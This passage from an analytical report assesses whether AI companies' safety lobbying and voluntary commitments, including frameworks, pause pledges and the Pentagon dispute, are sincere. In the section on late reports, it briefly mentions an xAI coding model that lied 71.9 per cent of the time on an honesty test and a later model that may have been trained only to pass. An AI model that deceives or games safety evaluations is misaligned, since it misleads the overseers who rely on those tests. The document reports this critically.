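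FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its member firms, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves its rules. Because the law requires almost every American stockbroker to belong, FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and an expelled firm cannot simply keep trading with the public. An AI body could bar a release if Congress gave it the same legal footing, but if the companies set it up by agreement, a company that disliked a decision could leave.

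Voluntary standards at first made more progress than mandatory rules. According to Rubio-Licht, Hassabis's essay prompted talks about an industry body, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were holding by September. OpenAI said it would build voluntary standards with or without government support, and that these should complement mandatory rules. The record of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code without penalties, is a reason for caution about voluntary standards. An agreement among competitors to hold back products could also violate competition law, which is a legitimate reason for the companies to want Congress involved.

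Musk proposed in September that companies test one another's models, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese firms. Rivals would have the skills and motivation to do this. They would also profit from delaying a competitor's product and might learn how it worked, so a company would have good reasons unrelated to safety for refusing a test.

Hassabis's proposal is so far weak evidence of his intentions, because a leader who wanted strict testing would propose such a body, and so would one who hoped an industry-run body would prevent a stricter law. He also does not control Google's lobbying, and Google has argued for overriding state laws. Google would provide stronger evidence if it supported a bill that made membership compulsory, or if it sent its next model to outside testers and held it back when they found a serious fault.

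### Reading a pattern of positions

A company can oppose a bill and still want regulation. The bill may put the duty on the wrong companies or put an agency with no experts in charge, and people who care about safety have more reason than most to object to a bad safety law. Support for a bill doesn't show that a company cares about safety if the bill requires only what the company already does. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks well before SB 53 required them.

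Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sincere company opposes half of all safety bills, because many are flawed, and an insincere one opposes 90 per cent. An observer who thinks a company is 50 per cent likely to be sincere should lower that estimate to about 36 per cent after it opposes one bill, and to about 9 per cent after it opposes four for unrelated reasons. Four refusals for the same reason are little more evidence than one. OpenAI's main objection to SB 1047 was that safety rules should be federal, so an observer could learn little from its positions on state bills until Congress had a proposal of its own. Altman's answer to the Senate in 2025 is therefore stronger evidence than the fight over SB 1047. OpenAI's support for federal audits in 2026 is also stronger evidence, but it suggests sincerity.

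Support for a bill is also stronger evidence of sincerity when it comes early. Perhaps half of sincere companies and 10 per cent of insincere ones would endorse a binding bill while it could still fail, so an endorsement would raise the same observer's estimate that a company is sincere from 50 to 83 per cent. After a governor has signed the bill, 90 per cent of sincere companies and 70 per cent of insincere ones might praise it, so praise would raise the estimate only to 56 per cent. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while it could still fail, and OpenAI praised it after it was signed.

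Anthropic's record is the more consistent of the two, but self-interest could explain part of it. Critics say that Anthropic wants rules in order to hold back competitors, a form of regulatory capture. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, said that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors" (quoted in Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). SB 53 is weak evidence for this criticism, because its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's other requests support the criticism better. When it announced its July donation, Anthropic also called for tighter controls on exporting AI chips and for action against rivals who train their models on the outputs of American ones. Both would hurt its Chinese competitors. The $40 million was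 less than 0.1 per cent of a year's revenue at the rate Anthropic had reached in May, so the company could have afforded it whatever its motive.

Researchers who study industry influence worry more about weak rules than about rules that hurt small firms. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts mostly feared that companies would bring about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, meaning that companies help decide which problems officials discuss. Thirteen named open advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academics. These are opinions from a small group and do not measure how much any law changed, but the bills since then mostly fit them. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act included duties such as reasonable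 care and a ban on dangerous releases, but the laws that governors eventually signed did not.

Meta's positions match its public statements best, since it has mostly resisted these rules and its leaders have not campaigned for strict ones. In 2025 it also set up super PACs to support friendly candidates for state office. An observer can learn what Meta wants from this record without judging whether anyone there is sincere. Musk's record is harder to interpret. He supported SB 1047 against the rest of the industry, even though it would have covered his own AI company, xAI. But xAI later sued to block a California law that requires developers to describe their training data.

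The FRONTIER Act is the best test for OpenAI so far, because it is federal, exempts small companies from the heaviest duties and contains the audits that OpenAI says it wants. Lehane has said which part the company likes, but an observer would learn more from seeing which parts its lobbyists ask Congress to remove.

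## Which AI safety commitments were kept, weakened or dropped?

AI companies lobby on duties that governments might impose on them, and they have also made many voluntary promises. Researchers have now checked many of these promises, mostly ones about safety frameworks.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models before release to find faults, to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and to report their models' abilities and limits. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and did not arrange for anyone to check whether companies kept them.

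In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies against 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company shared safety information with the government. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company. They agreed 76 per cent of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion with their colleagues. A company received credit only if it had published the evidence itself by the end of 2024.

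OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67, and Apple scored 13. The average was 53 per cent. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed in September averaged 45, perhaps because the first group was already doing more of what it had committed to. But chief executives who signed the Business Roundtable's statement on stakeholders early had worse records than those who signed later, so signing early is not a reliable sign of better conduct.

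The scores also varied widely by topic.

| Promise | Average score | What lies behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made sound and images | 92% | Half the companies make neither, so they pass automatically |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum for this, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
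| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The paper also gives 22.9 per cent for weights, but 17 per cent fits the company scores it reports. All 16 companies had published what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. None got credit for helping citizens to understand the technology.

A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. The companies had not agreed to publish evidence, apart from promising to report on their models, and a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. The low score for security is therefore a poor measure of how secure the companies are. Other scores are probably too high. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

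Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the companies behaved differently because of their promises. A company that already paid outsiders to report flaws would have scored the same if it had never signed. The study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, could compare members with non-members, but Wang and colleagues had no comparable companies that had refused to sign.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

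Sixteen companies made more demanding promises at a summit in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the list later grew to 20. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state in it the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not reduce a model's risk below that level.

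Twelve of the 20 companies published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Six published nothing, among them the French company Mistral and three Chinese companies. IBM only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight companies that failed to keep the promise. Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

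The companies with the best-known American models all eventually published a safety framework, so this promise was largely kept where it mattered most. But a careless company could publish one too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall.

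Those scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Smaller companies may find it easier to promise a lot because they are less likely to build a model that tests the promise. Still, all 12 companies scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could verify. Most used words like "severe" without defining them, so it would be hard to show that any of them had broken its commitments.

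Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outsiders would test its safeguards and that it would notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the August version, it said only that it "may" share fuller documents with outside testers and "may" notify the authorities. Google DeepMind had planned to treat a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace of AI research as a warning sign. It replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is harder to check. It also stopped naming the three internal councils that would review its decisions.

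Neither company clearly justified these edits. The companies may have been improving their internal rules while simplifying the public ones, and Google's later versions cover more dangers than its early ones. The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach, but only if they told the public why, so an unexplained change arguably broke a promise even if the new rule was better.

### The review of July 2026

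In July 2026, news outlets reported that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had found that AI companies had retreated from their safety promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and xAI an F. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, but this doesn't seem to have improved xAI's grade.

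The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. The table compares the earlier rules with those in force when the review came out.

| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It would not train or release a model capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards | It recommends such limits for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone |
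| OpenAI | It would not release a model if it rated the remaining risk above "medium" | It may adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It would put a model on hold, or take other precautions, if its safeguards were not ready | It may weigh a model's risk against the risk that competitors' models already pose |
| Meta | It would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce | Its chief AI officer or a safety director decides whether to approve a model |

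Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the experts share its worries. Four companies, including xAI, did not answer its survey, so the experts judged them mainly on public documents. Mistral objected that the grading penalizes companies whose models anyone can download and modify.

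These are good reasons not to rely much on the difference between a C and a D+. They hardly affect the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old frameworks with the new ones. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) said the companies had "quietly" backed away. That fits some of Google's and xAI's edits, but Anthropic announced its change and explained it at length.

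### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for much smaller amounts.

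The 20 per cent promise was less generous than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. On one reading, the team would have received 5 per cent of that amount each year. If, for illustration, OpenAI's capacity tripled every year, the team's share would have fallen below 2 per cent of the total after one year and to about 0.6 per cent after two. According to Fortune, people inside the company were unsure how to calculate the 20 per cent.

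Outsiders could not see how OpenAI divided up its computing power, so they could not check whether it kept its promise, even though the promise gave a precise figure. The evidence that OpenAI broke it comes from unnamed sources and from Jan Leike, one of the departing leaders, who said publicly that his team had been struggling for computing power. OpenAI could have answered them by publishing how it divided up its computing power.

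OpenAI may have meant the promise when it made it. ChatGPT's popularity made computing power scarce, and each chip given to the team could not serve paying customers. But observers want to know whether a leader keeps a promise when it becomes expensive, so the failure is still evidence even if OpenAI had a good excuse. If Fortune's sources are right, it is a reason to doubt OpenAI's other promises of resources unless outsiders can check them.

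### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

A sensible argument for the clause is that refusing to release a model prevents little harm if criminals can already get dangerous help from another company's similar model. But when several companies adopt the clause, each can use another's weak safeguards to justify lowering its own. If a careless company releases a model with safeguards worth 3 on a scale of 10, a company that had promised 8 may drop to 4 and still be more protective than its rival. The next company can then cite both. One of the institute's reviewers complained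 that frameworks throughout the industry excuse a company from strict rules when its competitors do not follow them.

The clause makes the framework weaker evidence of OpenAI's own caution, because OpenAI's safeguards can depend on what the least careful company in the market does. But OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so an unannounced one would be a clear breach.

### Google's list of things it would not build

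In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google responded with a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It deleted the list in February 2025. Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together on national security.

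Some people find that argument persuasive, and Google had warned in 2018 that the list might change. By dropping the list, Google gave up a rule that outsiders could apply. If Google had signed a contract to build a weapon while the list was in force, anyone who learned of the contract could have seen the breach. Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, and a weapons contract might or might not break those promises.

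The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also relaxed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Google's reversal is therefore weak evidence about Google in particular. It is stronger evidence that such promises lasted only while the political climate favored them, because companies with quite different reputations all relaxed their bans within about two years. Anthropic did keep its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, over which the US Department of War blacklisted it.

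### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. The policy set capability thresholds in advance and listed the safeguards each would require. Anthropic later described it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment was not conditional on what Anthropic's rivals did.

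Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced that promise with "recommendations for industry-wide safety", which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. The company says it will consider a pause, but its decision may depend on its competitors. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under those conditions, it would have no duty to delay if a competitor were ahead, even if its own model were dangerous.

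Anthropic also added commitments to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months and to have outsiders review them. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with competitors plays a major part. People outside the company can check whether the reports appear on time, but they can't easily check how much a comparison influenced a decision.

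Anthropic gave several reasons. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it did not make sense to be bound alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused and careless ones did not, and that one company could not achieve some of the strictest security measures without government help. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article based on the work of a watchdog called the Midas Project, quotes another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities".

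Karnofsky's reason is the most interesting because it concerns the quality of the evidence as well as the company's competitive position. Under the old policy, the people who measured a model's dangers knew that an alarming result could cost the company billions of dollars. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise with no outside checker can make a company's own tests less trustworthy. Having outsiders run the tests would also have relieved the pressure while keeping the promise.

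Kaplan's reason is a weaker explanation of what had changed. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors and that they might not pause. It could have promised then to pause only if others did, but that would have impressed fewer people. Instead it received credit for an unconditional promise for 29 months. In its defence, it had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, and they had done so only partly.

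Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted something like this in July 2024. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate costly safety rules for long, and that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient. Leicht is also the critic who later dismissed OpenAI's policy paper as public relations. Their prediction deserves some weight because it was specific and came 19 months ahead, although one correct forecast does not prove the theory behind it.

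Anthropic had also kept its old scaling policy separate from its legal obligations. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety framework they publish under it or face fines. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher calls much thinner than the scaling policy. If Anthropic had been certain it would keep the stricter policy, it could have submitted that and let the state enforce it. Its choice is only mild evidence that it already doubted it would keep the policy, because a cautious lawyer would advise almost any company to do the same. The fines would have been a small deterrent anyway, since the maximum of $1 million per violation is about half an hour's revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, as Anthropic nearly did at the time.

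### Late reports and rules that did not apply

Companies seldom announce that they are breaking a safety promise. More often they say that the promise did not cover the model in question.

| Model | What the company had promised | Why it said the promise did not apply or had been met |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | A safety report for each significant release | The release was experimental; a short report followed about three weeks later |
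| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | The same | The model was not among its most advanced |
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | No release if the model lied more than half the time on a standard test | The model was meant for coding |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour for a model rated "High" in cybersecurity | The rule was ambiguous and was meant only for models that can also work alone for long periods |
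| Google's Deep Think update, February 2026 | New tests after a material rise in performance | It ran on an older model that Google had already tested |

Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clearest case is xAI, which published its complete framework in August 2025, six months late, and within about a week released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. Gallagher argues that dishonesty may matter more in a model that writes and runs code than in a chatbot. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just under the limit. The company may have made the model more honest or just trained it until it passed, and the score would look the same either way.

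Google's updated Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said it ran on. A spokesperson later said that Google had done further safety tests, but the company did not publish them at the time. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would explain the higher score, but Google did not confirm this.

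The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the wording of OpenAI's own rule. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the rule was not ambiguous. OpenAI's reading depended on long-range autonomy, which the company acknowledged it had no reliable way to measure. So OpenAI decided what its rule meant and whether the model met it, and nobody outside the company could overrule that decision before release.

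The Midas Project looks for failures, so this list doesn't show how often companies apply their rules properly. Anthropic followed its policy in May 2025 by switching on stricter protections for its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help an amateur make a chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI did much the same two months later with a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on its own. However, about a week before Claude Opus 4's release, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered some employees who might steal the model.

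### What the surviving promises have in common

The promises companies kept most fully were to publish frameworks, describe what their models can do, and test models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also signed an agreement to share information about threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but did not say who had shared what.

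Cost seems to explain more of the pattern than anything else. A report on a model costs little next to training it, and customers want to read it. Giving up computing power or military contracts, or delaying a release by months, is expensive, and companies mostly weakened or dropped the promises that required it. The protections on Claude Opus 4 are an exception, since they cost money and probably annoyed some customers. But Anthropic could still sell the model, whereas a pause would have stopped it from selling anything new.

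A company can also keep an easy promise by doing the minimum. OpenAI has outsiders test its models, but the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI finished the outside tests of one model only after staff throughout the company had been using it for some time. Developers also pay some outside testers. A company could do all this sincerely, but it requires so little that an insincere one could do it too.

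Precise commitments helped outsiders notice failures more than they prevented them. Outsiders could see that xAI had missed a deadline and exceeded its own limit because both were numbers, but nobody can tell whether a company has kept a promise to act "as appropriate". Companies also have the most reason to rewrite precise rules, as Google did with its measure of the pace of research. If observers punish visible breaches and ignore vague promises, companies will learn to write vague commitments.

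The effect of outside checking is harder to judge because there has been so little of it. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 companies did not provide for even an internal audit. California's law adds a legal penalty, but companies still write the rules that the state enforces.

The companies' newest promises will be a small test of whether they keep their commitments. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the Trump administration in September 2026 that set no dates. In December they agreed to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January. Outsiders will easily see whether a company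 has hired an auditor. But the accord is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. The companies will also write the standards themselves, and Gallagher argues that an audit against a weak standard is easy to pass.

### Prudent revision or broken promise?

Companies can reasonably defend changing their frameworks. They wrote the first ones in 2023 and 2024, before anyone had built the models the rules were meant to govern. A company that learns a safety rule is mistaken should change it, and if it could never change its rules, it would be reluctant to write ambitious ones. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the White House on AI, made a related point about SB 53. He argued that the technology moves too fast for legislators to fix the best standards in advance, so it helps that the law leaves the details to the companies.

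Critics reply that if a company can rewrite a promise whenever it likes, the promise is no evidence of what the company will do later. In the toy example of a pledge to stop training, both the sincere and the insincere company made the pledge when the penalty for breaking it was too small. A right to revise the pledge has the same effect because it reduces the penalty to some embarrassment.

Both arguments can be right. Revising a promise may be the best decision at the time, and the original promise may still have been poor evidence. But the critics' conclusion goes slightly too far. Anthropic's old policy did affect its conduct while it lasted, as the release of Claude Opus 4 showed, so a promise that holds for two years has some value to anyone concerned about the next two years. The policy was much less useful to anyone relying on it for the most dangerous models, which had not yet arrived.

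How a company revises a commitment is also evidence of its sincerity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under competition as fierce as Anthropic's, 60 per cent of sincere companies and 90 per cent of insincere ones would openly drop an unconditional promise to pause. An observer who thought a company 50 per cent likely to be sincere should then lower that estimate to 40 per cent if it did so. A sincere company has less reason to weaken a rule without explanation. If only 10 per cent of sincere companies would do that, compared with 40 per cent of insincere ones, the estimate should fall from 50 to 20 per cent.

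Timing can also help show whether a company changed a rule because it learned something or because the change was convenient. A company can correct a flawed rule at any time, even if the correction makes the rule stricter. Loosening a rule days before it would have applied to a finished product is more suspicious, as when Anthropic changed its security standard in May 2025. Timing is less informative about OpenAI's clause on rivals. As far as outsiders know, no particular release depended on the clause when OpenAI adopted it, but the company was under steady pressure from Google, Anthropic and cheaper Chinese models.

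## When have AI companies or their staff paid a price for a stated position?

AI companies have mostly weakened their safety promises once keeping them became expensive, but in a few cases a company or an employee kept to a stated position at a loss. To judge whether an insincere person would have accepted the same loss, an observer should go by what the company or employee expected at the time, because a windfall or disaster they did not foresee could not have influenced their decision.

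### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. It had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contract still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that day that officials had threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use a Cold War-era law to take the software anyway.

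Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. The government had never before publicly applied that label to an American company, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*.

Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* that the refusal put a $200 million contract at risk. Anthropic's annualized revenue had just passed $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026), so the contract was worth about 1 per cent of a year's sales. The label put much more revenue at risk, because companies that sell to the military might stop using Claude. In March Anthropic's executives gave a federal court the following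 estimates, reported in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

| Business affected | Executives' estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected contracts with the department | More than $150 million a year |
| All expected public sector sales | More than $500 million a year |
| A partner's switch to a rival model for work at the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million in expected revenue |
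| Disrupted talks with financial institutions | About $180 million |
| The whole company in 2026 | "Multiple billions of dollars" |

More than 100 business customers had also contacted Anthropic with worries, and one financial technology company halved a $10 million contract.

These figures are probably on the high side, since Anthropic had to show serious harm to get the court to block the label. A few days earlier, on 5 March, Amodei had reassured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the label did not affect the "vast majority" of them. Both statements could be true, because the label may frighten off customers it does not legally affect. Lockheed Martin said it would look to other suppliers, while Microsoft's lawyers decided that the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defence. By May Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached nearly $47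 billion. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but the worst forecasts look doubtful.

The consequences for Anthropic are still growing, because the government applied the label under two laws and the courts have split. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down the first label and called the government's measures "illegal and baseless" (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the second, which rests on a broader 2018 law and bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon systems. Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for the full court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On 20 November Morse argued that the court would probably agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

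The judges also disagreed about what the government had punished. Lin found that it had retaliated against a critic and violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The appeals court found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. If Lin is right, AI leaders can be punished heavily just for stating a view that the administration dislikes, so some of their statements are costlier signals than they look. The appeals court's finding would mean that the case shows only the risk of refusing the government's terms.

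There is good reason to think an insincere leader would have given in. Officials had spelled out the penalties two days before Amodei refused. Just Security, a website on national security law, observed that defence work brings large, stable contracts and political goodwill, so a rival would have narrow commercial reasons to take Anthropic's place. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the department agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI may have cared about the same limits and obtained them on better terms. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* that OpenAI later had to amend the agreement, and that Altman conceded the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and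 sloppy".

An insincere leader of Anthropic might also have had reasons to refuse. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out before the deadline that Anthropic did not need the Pentagon's money and that its reputation for safety had helped it recruit leading researchers. Giving in would have damaged that reputation. Amodei may also have thought that Hegseth was bluffing, since the label was meant for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of sincere leaders and 20 per cent of insincere ones would have refused in his position. An observer who thought him 50 per cent likely to be sincere should then raise that estimate to 75 per cent, a change that few other acts by an AI company would justify.

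Anthropic gained customers almost at once. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States on 28 February, and more than a million people a day signed up for it in the following week, according to the company. Some of that growth would have happened anyway. Claude had already climbed from outside the top 100 at the start of the year to sixth place on 25 February, the day before Amodei refused, according to data cited by El-Taher (2026). Anthropic had also run a Super Bowl advertisement mocking OpenAI, as TechSpot noted. But the dispute had been in the news for several weeks, so it may have contributed to the earlier climb too.

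The new customers would weaken the evidence only if Amodei had foreseen them, and it is hard to believe he could have counted on them. He also seems to have wanted to end the public fight. He apologized for a leaked internal memo that attacked OpenAI and the administration, and offered Claude to the department at nominal cost while it found replacements.

The administration's hostility has outlasted the publicity. By June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). That month the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for all customers until officials lifted the order. It is unclear whether the restrictions were connected to the February dispute, but Anthropic's share prospectus listed both among the government actions that could hurt its business,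 according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic also warned in the prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic refused the Pentagon only two uses of Claude and supported its other military uses, including operational planning. It objected to autonomous weapons partly because today's models are too unreliable, so it could drop that limit as models improve without contradicting itself. In the same month, it abandoned its unconditional promise to pause development. A leader can be sincere about both issues and still treat them differently, since refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic money but with a pause it might have lost its place among the leading developers. The refusal is therefore good evidence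 that Anthropic will protect those two limits at considerable cost, but weak evidence that it would stop building a dangerous model.

### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but released it only in March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It later said that it had not wanted to speed up the race to build more capable AI. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* interpreted the delay as a costly signal of restraint and contrasted it with the launch of ChatGPT, which it argued had encouraged other companies to cut corners.

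ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months of its release, and for years it was the chatbot most people thought of. Anthropic might have had that position if it had released Claude first, so in hindsight holding Claude back looks like an enormous sacrifice.

Critics can reasonably reply that Anthropic had no reason in 2022 to place a high value on what it gave up by delaying, even though it turned out to be valuable, because nobody knew how popular chatbots would be. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and its own staff were surprised by the response. Anthropic was a young company with few people to sell or support a product, and it would have needed a great deal of computing power to serve millions of users. A company interested only in profit might also have spent those months fixing faults.

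The secrecy of the delay is some evidence that Anthropic was sincere. Few outsiders knew that Claude existed in the summer of 2022, so the company could not have won much praise for holding it back. A company that only wanted a reputation for restraint would have had more reason to announce the delay. But because the decision was private, outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the motive, and the company has benefited from that account since. CSET advised leaders to consider how they reveal a capability as well as whether to reveal it. A dated public statement in 2022, with an outside tester confirming that the model was ready, would have been much easier to interpret.

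The delay is also weak evidence of how Anthropic behaved later. By March 2024 the company was releasing models that competed with the best available, and OpenAI and Google had to respond.

The passage was controversial because Toner sat on OpenAI's board and the report compared the company unfavourably with a rival. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Altman had complained to her that it could harm OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic analysis for policymakers. OpenAI's leaders then discussed whether she should leave the board. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

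Toner and Altman have since given different accounts. Toner said in 2024 that after the report came out, Altman misled other directors to push her off the board. Altman said he had believed a director was harming OpenAI and that he should have handled the matter with more grace. The board's reasons for dismissing him went well beyond the report, so her departure was not simply a consequence of praising Anthropic. Still, she had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor of the company she helped govern, so she probably believed what she wrote, though her interpretation of the delay could still be wrong.

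In his complaint, Altman worried about the effect that talk of costly signals could have on a regulator, so he probably didn't consider it harmless academic theory. He seems to have expected officials to treat a director's opinion of OpenAI's caution as informative, perhaps more so than anything OpenAI said about itself.

### Moonshot's choice about hacking

The Chinese company Moonshot accepted a loss in performance that outsiders can partly measure. *The Next Web* reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The model scored 81 per cent on a hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent with the material included, so it failed twice as many tasks. The removal also made the model worse for some honest customers, because security staff who use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems need much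 the same skills as attackers.

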